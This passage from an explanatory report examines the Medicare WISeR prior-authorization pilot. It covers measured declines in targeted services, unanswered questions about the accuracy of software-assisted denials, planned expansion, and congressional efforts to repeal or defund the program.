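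Figures in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) imply that use of the targeted services fell by roughly 16%. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0%, or about 110 visits a month, and the other services fell by 19.5%, or about 56 visits. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a fall of about 20% in the targeted services, but that number fits only the second group.

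The pilot probably caused most of this decline, since Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in services that did not need approval. But they counted treatments, which can't show whether the missing ones would have helped. A patient whom the company rightly refused an injection looks the same in the data as one who needed it and gave up trying to get it. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

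Some of the decline may also be temporary. Patients still waiting for approval in June count as untreated even if they had the procedure in July, and some doctors may have done procedures early, in December, to avoid the new rules. Figures for the second half of 2026 should help show how much of the decline lasts.

### Questions the public record cannot answer

The released documents describe the rules and the early administrative failures in detail. They leave the main questions about the quality of the reviews open:

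- How many refusals were wrong? Only a blind re-review by physicians with no financial stake could show this.
- What does a clinician see before she refuses a request, how long does she spend on it, and how often does she reject the software's recommendation?
- Does the software make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others?
- What happened to the patients who went without treatment? Some may have recovered or found a better alternative, while others may still be in pain.

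CMS could answer part of the first question now by publishing its audit results for each company and service. The answers will matter more if the pilot grows. According to EFF, possible additions in a June 2025 planning document include cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, and some of the added services would need urgent approval. Companies failed to meet a three-day limit for back injections, and missing it for urgent services would be far more dangerous.

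### WISeR in Congress

GAO's May decision, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), also found that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The finding did not stop the pilot, but it gave opponents a faster way to try to repeal it. A House member introduced a repeal resolution on 19 May, according to LegiList's *HJRES 187* (2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines not to take up a similar resolution from Senator Ron Wyden.

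Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December, so the next spending bill could include the ban. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, Hanson reports.
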